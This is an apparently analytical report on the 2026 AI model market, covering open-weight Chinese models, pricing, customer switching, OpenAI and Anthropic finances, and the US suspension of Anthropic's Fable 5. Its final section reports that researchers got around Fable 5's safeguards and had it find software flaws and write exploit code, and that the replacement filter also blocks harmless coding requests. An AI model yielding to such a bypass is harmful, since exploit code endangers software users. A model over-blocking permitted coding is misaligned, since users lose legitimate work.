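Hassabis's doubt about whether Chinese labs can invent has held up less well. K3 uses a new version of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each token to the others. Moonshot says its new architecture makes K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Even Mistral's flagship had run on a Chinese architecture since December 2025, according to Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois*. Chinese labs do invent things, but so far they have used their inventions to follow competitors more cheaply, and none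 of their models has taken the overall lead.

### How a free model limits a leader's prices

Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips and a suitable license can sell access to the model. The company didn't pay for the training, so its price only has to cover chips, power, staff and some profit. Customers can switch between hosts of the same model and get the same kind of answers, so competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running the model.

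That price also matters to customers who stay with a closed model, because it is what they would pay if they left. Suppose a task costs p on a hosted open model, the closed model's better work is worth an extra v, and switching costs s per task when spread over all the tasks. A closed lab can charge up to p + v + s per task before the customer would do better to leave.

Suppose p is $2, v is $1.50 and s is 50 cents. The most the lab can charge is $4. If a new open model then closes most of the quality gap, v might fall to 25 cents, which lowers the limit to $2.75 even though the closed model has not changed. The customer can benefit without leaving, as long as the lab believes the customer could leave. Moonshot has also tried to lower s by having K3 accept requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so developers can redirect much of their existing software without rewriting it.

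K3 fits this theory poorly because so few companies can host it. At four bits per parameter, its weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than half the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Smaller models fit on cheaper machines, so more companies host them.

Arena lists Anthropic's Opus models, which are closed and rank near the top of its text leaderboard, at $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output. Axios put K3's price 40% below that of Opus 4.8, which works out to $3 and $15. A company that sends a model 900 million tokens a month and receives 100 million back, the nine-to-one mix that Tunguz uses, would pay $7,000 a month for Opus 4.8 and $4,200 for K3.

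| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most expensive listed models | $10 | $50 | $14,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $3 | $15 | $4,200 |
| Closed models from Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 | $1,550 |
| Closed models from Google | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1,050 |

The company would save $2,800 a month by moving from Opus 4.8 to K3, but it would save more by moving to Google or Meta, whose closed models also rank in Arena's top ten. Much of the pressure on prices therefore comes from rich American companies undercutting one another. This competition still supports Mensch's forecast of several suppliers, though it isn't the reason he gives, and Google and Meta can stop undercutting rivals at any time.

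List prices can be misleading because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. K3 always reasons before it answers, by default at maximum effort, which adds tokens. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 and GLM-5.3 each cost about $2 a task. Mistral Large 4 cost $1.13, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better than Large 4 for 27 cents. In July, by Tunguz's count, the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. The strongest pressure from open models therefore comes from the cheap ones, which are good enough for a lot of work.

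Anthropic still charges $10 and $50 for its most expensive listed models. Some customers evidently value the extra quality enough to pay several times the price of K3, so the top of the model layer is hardly "a free layer". *造，还是投降？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes two markets. It compares the lower one, which covers email, customer service and translation, to water or electricity. The upper one covers cyber defense, research and critical infrastructure, and the commentary likens it to the arms trade, with licenses and lists of friendly countries.

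The boundary between the two has been moving up into the sales where a leader has the most to lose. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its sales.

### The customer that left Mistral

Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that presents itself as green and independent of foreign Big Tech, is the best-known European example of this kind of switching. Its users include Germany's environment ministry and Britain's National Health Service. In May 2026, Ecosia replaced OpenAI with Mistral. The company said in its announcement, *Our AI just got even better*, that it was running its AI "almost entirely on a European model provider" and hoped this might one day let it host the AI itself.

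Less than five months later, Ecosia was leaving Mistral. Its founder and chief executive, Christian Kroll, told Politico in an interview published on 6 October that the company was moving to Qwen, GLM and Kimi through Melious, a German platform that hosts open models. Kroll said the change had roughly halved costs while improving quality and performance, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026). Melious says it runs the models on servers in eight EU countries and keeps the data in Europe.

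Kroll complained that Mistral's servers were often overloaded, that Ecosia was too big a customer for it, and that its quality was a year behind its competitors'. He also disliked France's reliance on nuclear power and thought that a company dependent on foreign investors wasn't truly sovereign. Mistral did not answer Politico's request for comment, but its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, had said at a press conference the day before that customers should try the new model as soon as possible.

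Kroll is a first-hand source for the saving, but the only one. Politico published no invoices, benchmarks or starting costs, as 송 pointed out. The comparison may also not reflect Mistral's best work. Ecosia used Mistral Small 3.2 for its search summaries, according to its help page, and 송 reported that its chat feature used Mistral Small 4. Models like K3, which cost about $2 for a hard task, are unlikely to be cheaper than these Mistral models, so Ecosia probably saved money by using smaller Chinese models for simple jobs or by getting better terms from Melious.

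A saving of this size would matter a great deal to Ecosia, because its search is free and advertising is its only income. In Asplund's *Product manager at Ecosia on building AI-powered summaries with search*, a manager described paying an earlier supplier, Exa, about $300,000 a month for summaries that appeared some 500,000 times a day, or roughly two cents each time. If Mistral charged a similar amount, halving the bill would save around $1.8 million a year.

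Ecosia's case is good evidence for Mensch's forecast, though it is bad news for his company, Mistral. Ecosia changed its main AI supplier twice in a few months, so it can't have been very locked in. It left the American leader and didn't go back. It now rents interchangeable models from a host and can switch models if the price rises. This is roughly the market Mensch describes, except that he expected Mistral to do well in it. However, search summaries are among the easiest AI products to move to another supplier. A bank with a model built into its internal systems would find switching harder.

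Although Mistral stands for European independence, it had already accepted part of the logic. On 11 August it opened its platform to other labs' models, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, according to Le Recul.

Running a model in Europe protects the data but doesn't change what the model learned in training. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested models available from European providers with questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and collected more than 4,400 answers. Of the answers from the GLM model that Mistral offers, 64% in Chinese and 47% in English were propaganda or refusals. That is a drawback of using the cheaper model in a search engine, which summarizes the news among other things. Mistral Medium, a French model, also denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, so choosing a European developer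 doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

### What could end the pressure

Chinese developers may depend on the companies they are undercutting. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

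Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

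If the official is right, the followers need a leader to copy, and American labs could lengthen their lead by blocking the copying, though this is hard to do while selling the same model to millions of people. K3's uneven results are consistent with some dependence on distillation, which The Decoder raised as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploiting software. Closed models often refuse requests to exploit software, so K3 would have had fewer good answers to learn from. But distillation can't explain everything, because a model's outputs don't reveal how to build a better attention mechanism, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at breaking into programs even though Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale.

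Chips are a more serious constraint. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, so they did not have to import them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips overseas.

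If each new Moonshot model arrives four months behind the frontier and releases are six months apart, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next release, and averages seven. If releases are a year apart, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. Other Chinese labs could release models in between, unless the rule slows them all at the same time.

China can't easily make up the difference at home. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest, but Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

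Chinese labs have so far done well with relatively little compute. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations and, more speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute if both estimates are roughly right. A lab can't repeat this forever if its rivals' budgets keep growing faster than its own, and the overseas data centers helped Chinese labs keep up.

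The developers could also stop publishing their models' weights. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid service, and Meta, which did much to popularize open weights with its Llama models, keeps Muse Spark closed. A company that is behind has good reason to publish its weights, because doing so wins users who would otherwise ignore it. As it catches up, it has more to sell and less reason to share, and K3's license may be an early sign of this. Buyers have no say over when the next version comes out or on what terms.

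Governments may also intervene. Four days after Mistral began hosting GLM-5.2, the US government said it would ask its partners to choose sides, Le Recul reported. European restrictions on Chinese models in critical industries would remove the cheap alternative for the customers who have the most to fear from a single supplier.

Export rules can't recall the weights that Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have already published, and chip controls on China don't stop a host in Germany from running them. But while the frontier advances by 14 points a year, a model without updates soon falls too far behind to compete for the hardest work. Ecosia could still be using K3 to summarize search results in 2028 without affecting what Anthropic charges for its best model.

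## OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, costs and hold on customers

Many customers do pay those prices. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI took in $10 billion. If one or two firms end up with most of the revenue from AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely candidates.

### The two companies' accounts

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November in an amended filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes them. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from what it told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects these figures from several news reports.

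| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Adjusted margins leave out some costs, mainly the shares that companies give their staff. OpenAI's adjusted margin of −109% means it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, before counting that stock pay. Its adjusted loss was $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports $2.6 billion in stock pay, which brings the total to the $13.5 billion operating loss that Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

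Anthropic is close to breaking even. It blamed its operating loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The loss also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

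The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable, as Dina noted. When a cloud company resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, but OpenAI leaves out the partner's cut of some similar sales. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came through cloud companies, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). If they kept 30% of those sales (an invented figure), counting only Anthropic's share would reduce its quarterly revenue from $17 billion to about $14.5 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

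A year earlier OpenAI was ahead, with revenue of roughly $3.5 billion a quarter to Anthropic's $1.4 billion. Anthropic first passed it in the second quarter of 2026. In twelve months, OpenAI went from more than twice Anthropic's revenue to about 60% of it, which supports Mensch's view that leads don't last. But both companies grew very fast, and Anthropic was already one of the two firms that might dominate.

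OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below its own expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year. Landymore explains that OpenAI combines what it earns from current subscriptions with a forecast of how much customers will use its products. The lack of growth was at least partly due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That model had roughly tied for first place on Epoch's index, so a lab can match its rivals on capability and still disappoint its customers.

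OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. But a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at this year's burn rate.

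Anthropic's biggest risk is further off and comes from its commitments to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments outside that total. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would need 13 years to take in $895 billion. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes much of the money for cloud capacity even if its customers use little of it. Most competitors cannot make commitments this large, but such commitments could also leave a leader whose growth stops in worse trouble than a follower that owes little.

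### Shares of business spending

The most detailed figures on what businesses spend are in *2026* (2026), a report that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published on 3 November. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic (凤凰网, *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司*, 2026). For the report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies between 8 and 26 September, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

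Menlo estimates that businesses worldwide spend $176.8 billion a year on using AI, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive $122.7 billion of it, or 69%, up from 50% a year earlier. Menlo also gives shares of spending on APIs, which let a company's own software send requests to a model.

| Share of business API spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
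| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 5% |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share rose from 67% to 86%. This is the strongest revenue evidence against Mensch's forecast, because two firms hold well over half the market and their share is growing even though close substitutes cost much less. However, two years is a short time in a young market, and a survey of Americans is poor evidence about China, where neither company offers its models.

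Menlo's total may also be too high. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, or perhaps $25 billion to $30 billion. Even if all of Anthropic's customers were businesses, Google would need another $25 billion to $30 billion to reach Menlo's figure, which seems a lot for a company with 9% of API spending. Anthropic's sales were rising quickly in September, which may explain part of the difference.

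Open-weight models, Mensch's side of the debate, grew their share of American businesses' token use from 11% to 19% in the year to September, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The average price was 13 cents per million tokens for open models and about 70 cents for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending, which matches the reported share.

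Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards and manages companies' expenses, tracks its customers' actual payments instead of polling managers. In July, its data put Anthropic at almost 44% and OpenAI at almost 40% among business users, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). The data covered more than 70,000 American companies but included too many technology firms and too few large corporations to represent the whole market.

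OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly the same number of customers, but Menlo puts Anthropic far ahead in API spending. Both can be true because a few customers spend far more than the rest. Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses, or about 850 in a sample of some 85,000, provide 80% of the two companies' revenue. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 a month per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall.

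Many of these heavy users depend on venture capital, and Kharazian warns that their spending tends to move together. They probably also have the engineers to change suppliers quickly. A few hundred decisions to switch could reorder the market, and a bad year for start-up funding could hurt both leaders at once. Growth in total AI spending has already slowed in Ramp's data, to 1.65% in October.

### Why high fixed costs favor few firms

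Training is a fixed cost for an AI lab, because a model costs the same to train whether it has a thousand users or a billion. In an example with invented numbers, training a model costs $10 billion, serving it costs $1 per million tokens, and the market uses 20 billion units of a million tokens each.

A single firm can spread its $10 billion training cost over all 20 billion units, which adds 50 cents to each and brings the average cost to $1.50. If four firms each train a model and split the market equally, each spreads its $10 billion over only 5 billion units, which adds $2.00 to each and brings the average cost to $3.00. Together the four spend $60 billion to supply what one firm could supply for $30 billion, a situation economists call a natural monopoly.

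Anthropic's accounts look similar. By Kahn's figures, it spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and future models. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, which left $13.9 billion after serving costs, enough to cover the research spending. If two companies had split Anthropic's customers evenly at the same prices, and each had spent as much on research, both would have lost money.

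High fixed costs don't guarantee that one firm wins, though. Suppose the four firms in the example sell identical models at $3.00 a unit, which just covers their costs. Training is already paid for, so serving one more unit costs only $1. A firm that cuts its price to $2.90 and captures the whole market would take in $58 billion against costs of $30 billion. Its rivals would cut their prices too, and each firm has a reason to keep cutting while the price is above $1. At $1, the firms cover their serving costs but recover none of the $10 billion each spent on training.

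Three of the firms might give up, and the fourth could then raise its price. But prices needn't fall that far if the products differ. One model may be better at coding and another at reading documents, and their users won't switch to save ten cents. A firm with a quarter of the market breaks even if it can charge $2 more than its serving cost.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. A firm with enough chips to serve only 5 billion units can't take over the market however little it charges, so it gains nothing by starting a price war. This was roughly the situation in 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra for compute at short notice and Mensch told CNBC that tokens were scarce. The leaders have ordered data centers, and if these end the shortage, price competition could become much harsher.

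Firms can also survive on subsidies. OpenAI's investors are covering losses larger than its sales, Google can fund its models with advertising profits, and a government might pay to keep a national supplier in business. These subsidies can preserve competition for years, but they also push down the prices that unsubsidized firms can charge.

The number of firms that can break even is roughly n = mQ/F, where m is each firm's margin per unit after serving costs, Q is the size of the market in units and F is each firm's training cost. With a margin of $2, a market of 20 billion units and a training cost of $10 billion, four firms can break even. That number rises to eight if the market doubles and training costs stay the same, but falls to two if the market grows fivefold and training costs rise tenfold.

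Mensch's forecast therefore depends partly on whether demand grows faster than the cost of developing leading models. Menlo estimates that business spending on using AI rose more than fivefold in a year, from $33 billion to $176.8 billion, and that companies are spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models. If training costs grow more slowly than demand, more firms can survive, provided the new customers don't all go to OpenAI and Anthropic.

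### How customers become dependent

A supplier can also keep its margin by being hard to leave. A company that wants a model to answer questions about its contracts has to connect the model to the files, decide which employees may see what, and get its lawyers to approve the arrangement. If it switches suppliers, it has to do much of this again.

Agents make it even harder for companies to change models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. Companies run agents on orchestration platforms, which control the tools each agent may use and pass work between agents. If the model's maker also owns the platform, a company that changes models may have to rebuild its agents.

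Workflows, the routines in which people and software use a model, are harder to see on a balance sheet. Over months, staff adapt their instructions and checks to the mistakes one model tends to make. A company that switches to a rival with the same average score has to test everything again, because the rival makes different mistakes.

Suppose a bank has 200 such workflows and retesting each costs $20,000, so switching costs $4 million (again, invented figures). If a cheaper model saves $1 million a month, the bank recovers this in four months. If it saves only $100,000 a month, that takes more than three years, by which time both models will be obsolete. Lock-in therefore protects a supplier much better against slightly cheaper rivals than against much cheaper ones. Coding agents may also weaken lock-in, since they can do some of the work of switching suppliers.

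Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, used an August survey to distinguish companies that use an agent platform from those that build mainly on it. Of the 75 companies using OpenAI's platform, 52 called it their primary one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's. Among the 162 companies that named a primary platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

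The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one for API spending, where Anthropic has 55%. Many companies seem to buy Anthropic's models without building their agents on its platform, which would make it easier for them to leave. The remaining 32% of companies chose other platforms, so this part of the market looks less concentrated than the sale of models. The sample is small, but lock-in through agents may help OpenAI or Google more than Anthropic.

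### Mensch's July warning

In his July 2026 LinkedIn post about the "immense leverage" of closed providers, Mensch also told businesses to adopt open models and open data systems and to build their own training "flywheels", according to Stan. In such a flywheel, a company improves its own model with data from its daily work, the better model gets more use, and that use produces more data. Mistral's Studio and Forge products are meant for building these flywheels.

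If closed providers have as much leverage as Mensch claimed, Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to keep their 86% even after rivals catch up, and his forecast would be wrong about revenue. Evidence from 2026 suggests that their leverage is weaker.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut prices, whereas a supplier with great leverage would normally raise them. Nolan found that price reductions and contractual discounts had cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion. OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter was partly due to what Dina called "aggressive price cuts".

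Contracts don't tie customers down much either. In its filing, Anthropic told investors that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Its contract figures support this warning, although companies routinely list even remote risks in such filings. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, less than three months' revenue. Its own spending commitments are now more than 80 times as large as those contracted sales.

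Anthropic is trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. Low prices now could therefore increase its leverage over customers. A company that signs for three years to get a discount is less free to use a better model that comes out next spring.

Mensch's argument was stronger on data. Anthropic told users of Fable 5 that it had to keep their data for 30 days, and Сизов reported that this angered some of them. Kharazian attributed the model's disappointing uptake partly to its price and to the retention rules, which regulators had set. But keeping data for a month is much less serious than learning from it to compete with customers, and these customers could buy something else.

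The coding tool Cursor is a better example of the danger. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor with its models, then reversed the decision. OpenAI sells a coding tool of its own, so this looks like the kind of treatment Mensch warned successful customers to expect. But by the time of the report, OpenAI's growth had stalled and it was expanding its partnerships with Amazon and Salesforce. It is hard for a provider to punish customers when it badly needs sales.

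### Using several models at once

A company that already uses two suppliers can move work between them without starting from scratch. Ramp's data suggest that using two is common, but this depends on what the percentages measure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses in Ramp's sample paid for some AI product in September. If July's figures of 44% for Anthropic and 40% for OpenAI are also shares of all businesses in the sample, they add up to 84%, so at least 28% of businesses, or half of those buying AI, must have been paying both. If they are shares of AI buyers only, the two groups needn't overlap.

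Marshall's survey also suggests that many companies use more than one supplier. Twenty-eight of the 45 companies using Anthropic's agent platform did not call it their primary one, and most of those 28 presumably used another. But a company with two suppliers can't necessarily swap them freely. It may use Claude for coding and ChatGPT for office work, and find it hard to replace either.

GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its launch, according to 虎嗅网. Some customers probably stayed with older OpenAI models, so the difference exaggerates how many left. Still, businesses that had rushed to adopt GPT-6 in September did not automatically move to GPT-6.2 in November. Forlini reported that Google's new Neon model was meanwhile gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's users are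 unusually free to switch, since the service exists for that purpose.

Complaints about cost have been less damaging than they sounded. In June an AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% in the next quarter, so spending by other customers more than made up for any who left.

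The evidence fits a market in which customers can leave OpenAI and Anthropic but mostly stay because they think the models are worth the money. This is better for Mensch's argument than true lock-in would be, because a rival with a clearly better model could win sales within weeks. Rivals that only match the leaders' quality at a much lower price have so far gained a lot of token usage but little revenue.

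### Economists' arguments and Gahntz's four markets

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described fierce competition among model makers but argued that economies of scale and scope could later reduce the number of firms. Their worries included "tipping", in which a small advantage reinforces itself until one company has nearly the whole market, and vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of the business, such as computing power, models and applications.

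Menlo's figures fit the prediction of fewer firms. They fit tipping less well, because if the market had tipped toward OpenAI, Anthropic could hardly have overtaken it. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, compares the industry with cloud computing, where several companies may succeed but only if they can sustain massive investment. It argues that as models become more alike, scale, distribution and access to money matter more than small improvements in intelligence. If so, Mensch could be right that one or two firms won't dominate, but Mistral could still lack the money to survive.

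In *Who Wins AI?* (December 2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, describes four scenarios based on how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. The last column of the table shows what each scenario would mean for Mensch's forecast.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where the value goes | Mensch's forecast about revenue |
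|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution | Right |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Computing infrastructure | Right if more than two producers survive |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general-purpose work | Low | Firms with special data and ties to an industry | Right |
| Big AI | No | High | The leading labs and Big Tech | Wrong, or barely right |

Developing frontier models takes a lot of capital. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research in six months, and OpenAI is finding it hard to raise even $20 billion. Chinese labs have shown that following is much cheaper by nearly matching GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the compute. This difference in cost favors a market with a few leaders and many followers.

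Buyers don't yet treat models as interchangeable. They pay about five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones and still use closed models for 81% of the work. This preference and the cost of training put the top of the market in Big AI for now. Routine work such as search summaries is closer to Generic AI, because many hosts sell access to the same free models at low prices.

Brent Crude AI, named after a grade of oil, is a plausible next step if the leaders' models become hard to tell apart. But the invented example shows that when companies sell identical products and have high fixed costs, none of them can recover the cost of training. Oil producers can make money because output is limited, sometimes by agreement. To make money, AI producers would need a lasting shortage of chips or power, or so few competitors that none of them started a price war.

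Specialized Frontiers is the scenario closest to Mensch's hopes, and Gahntz considers it Europe's strongest because of the continent's industrial base. There is little sign of it in the spending figures. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $77.3 billion a year on AI applications, including $34 billion on coding tools and $25 billion on chatbots and office assistants. About three-quarters of the spending therefore goes on work that differs little between industries. The remaining $18 billion or so a year goes on more specialized work, and could support several companies like Mistral without making them rivals to the leaders.

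Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the leading labs' enormous valuations. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion was in effect betting against Mensch, and by 4 December the shares had risen 45%. Investors have been wrong about new technologies before, and these shares have existed for only a few weeks.

Suppliers of chips and computing power win in all four of Gahntz's scenarios. Amazon and Google are in a strong position because they rent computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing ones of their own. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI for cloud computing alone. If ten model makers survived but all rented computing capacity from the same few companies, Mensch's forecast about models would be correct, but much of the money would still go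 to those companies.

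## Washington's suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI can sell worldwide only as long as the US government allows it. On 12 June 2026, about a month before Mensch's interview with The Economist, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Ten days earlier, Mensch had warned of this risk on CNBC.

### The 18 days

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and government letters that reporters saw.

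| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House issues an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials in Washington |
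| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

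The order covered every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users. Some news reports mention only the foreigners the order targeted. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

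The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported, based on a copy, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named a danger without explaining how these models created it.

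The explanation, which came out later, was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every weaker model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could write the same code. If so, the order could not deny China that particular ability. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter.

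A senior administration official blamed the suspension on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

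The 18 days run from the order to its withdrawal. Fable 5's users waited a day longer, and those who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited even longer. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for partners abroad, so some foreign security teams probably went without it for more than 18 days.

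Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

### What Europeans said and bought

Mensch told Nolan in August that the episode had been "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". He advised them to own their AI so that nobody could turn it off "from one day to another". Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* that by 17 June he had used the attention to announce a new open-weight model for the summer.

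Politicians who agree on little else also called for sovereign AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among them.

The French government acted first. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million of public investment in AI and a chatbot built on Mistral's models for one million civil servants (Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, 2026). He also said the domestic intelligence agency would drop Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The government had already tried the chatbot on 10,000 officials, and an intelligence agency doesn't choose a new supplier in four days, so the suspension probably affected the timing of these announcements more than the decisions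 behind them.

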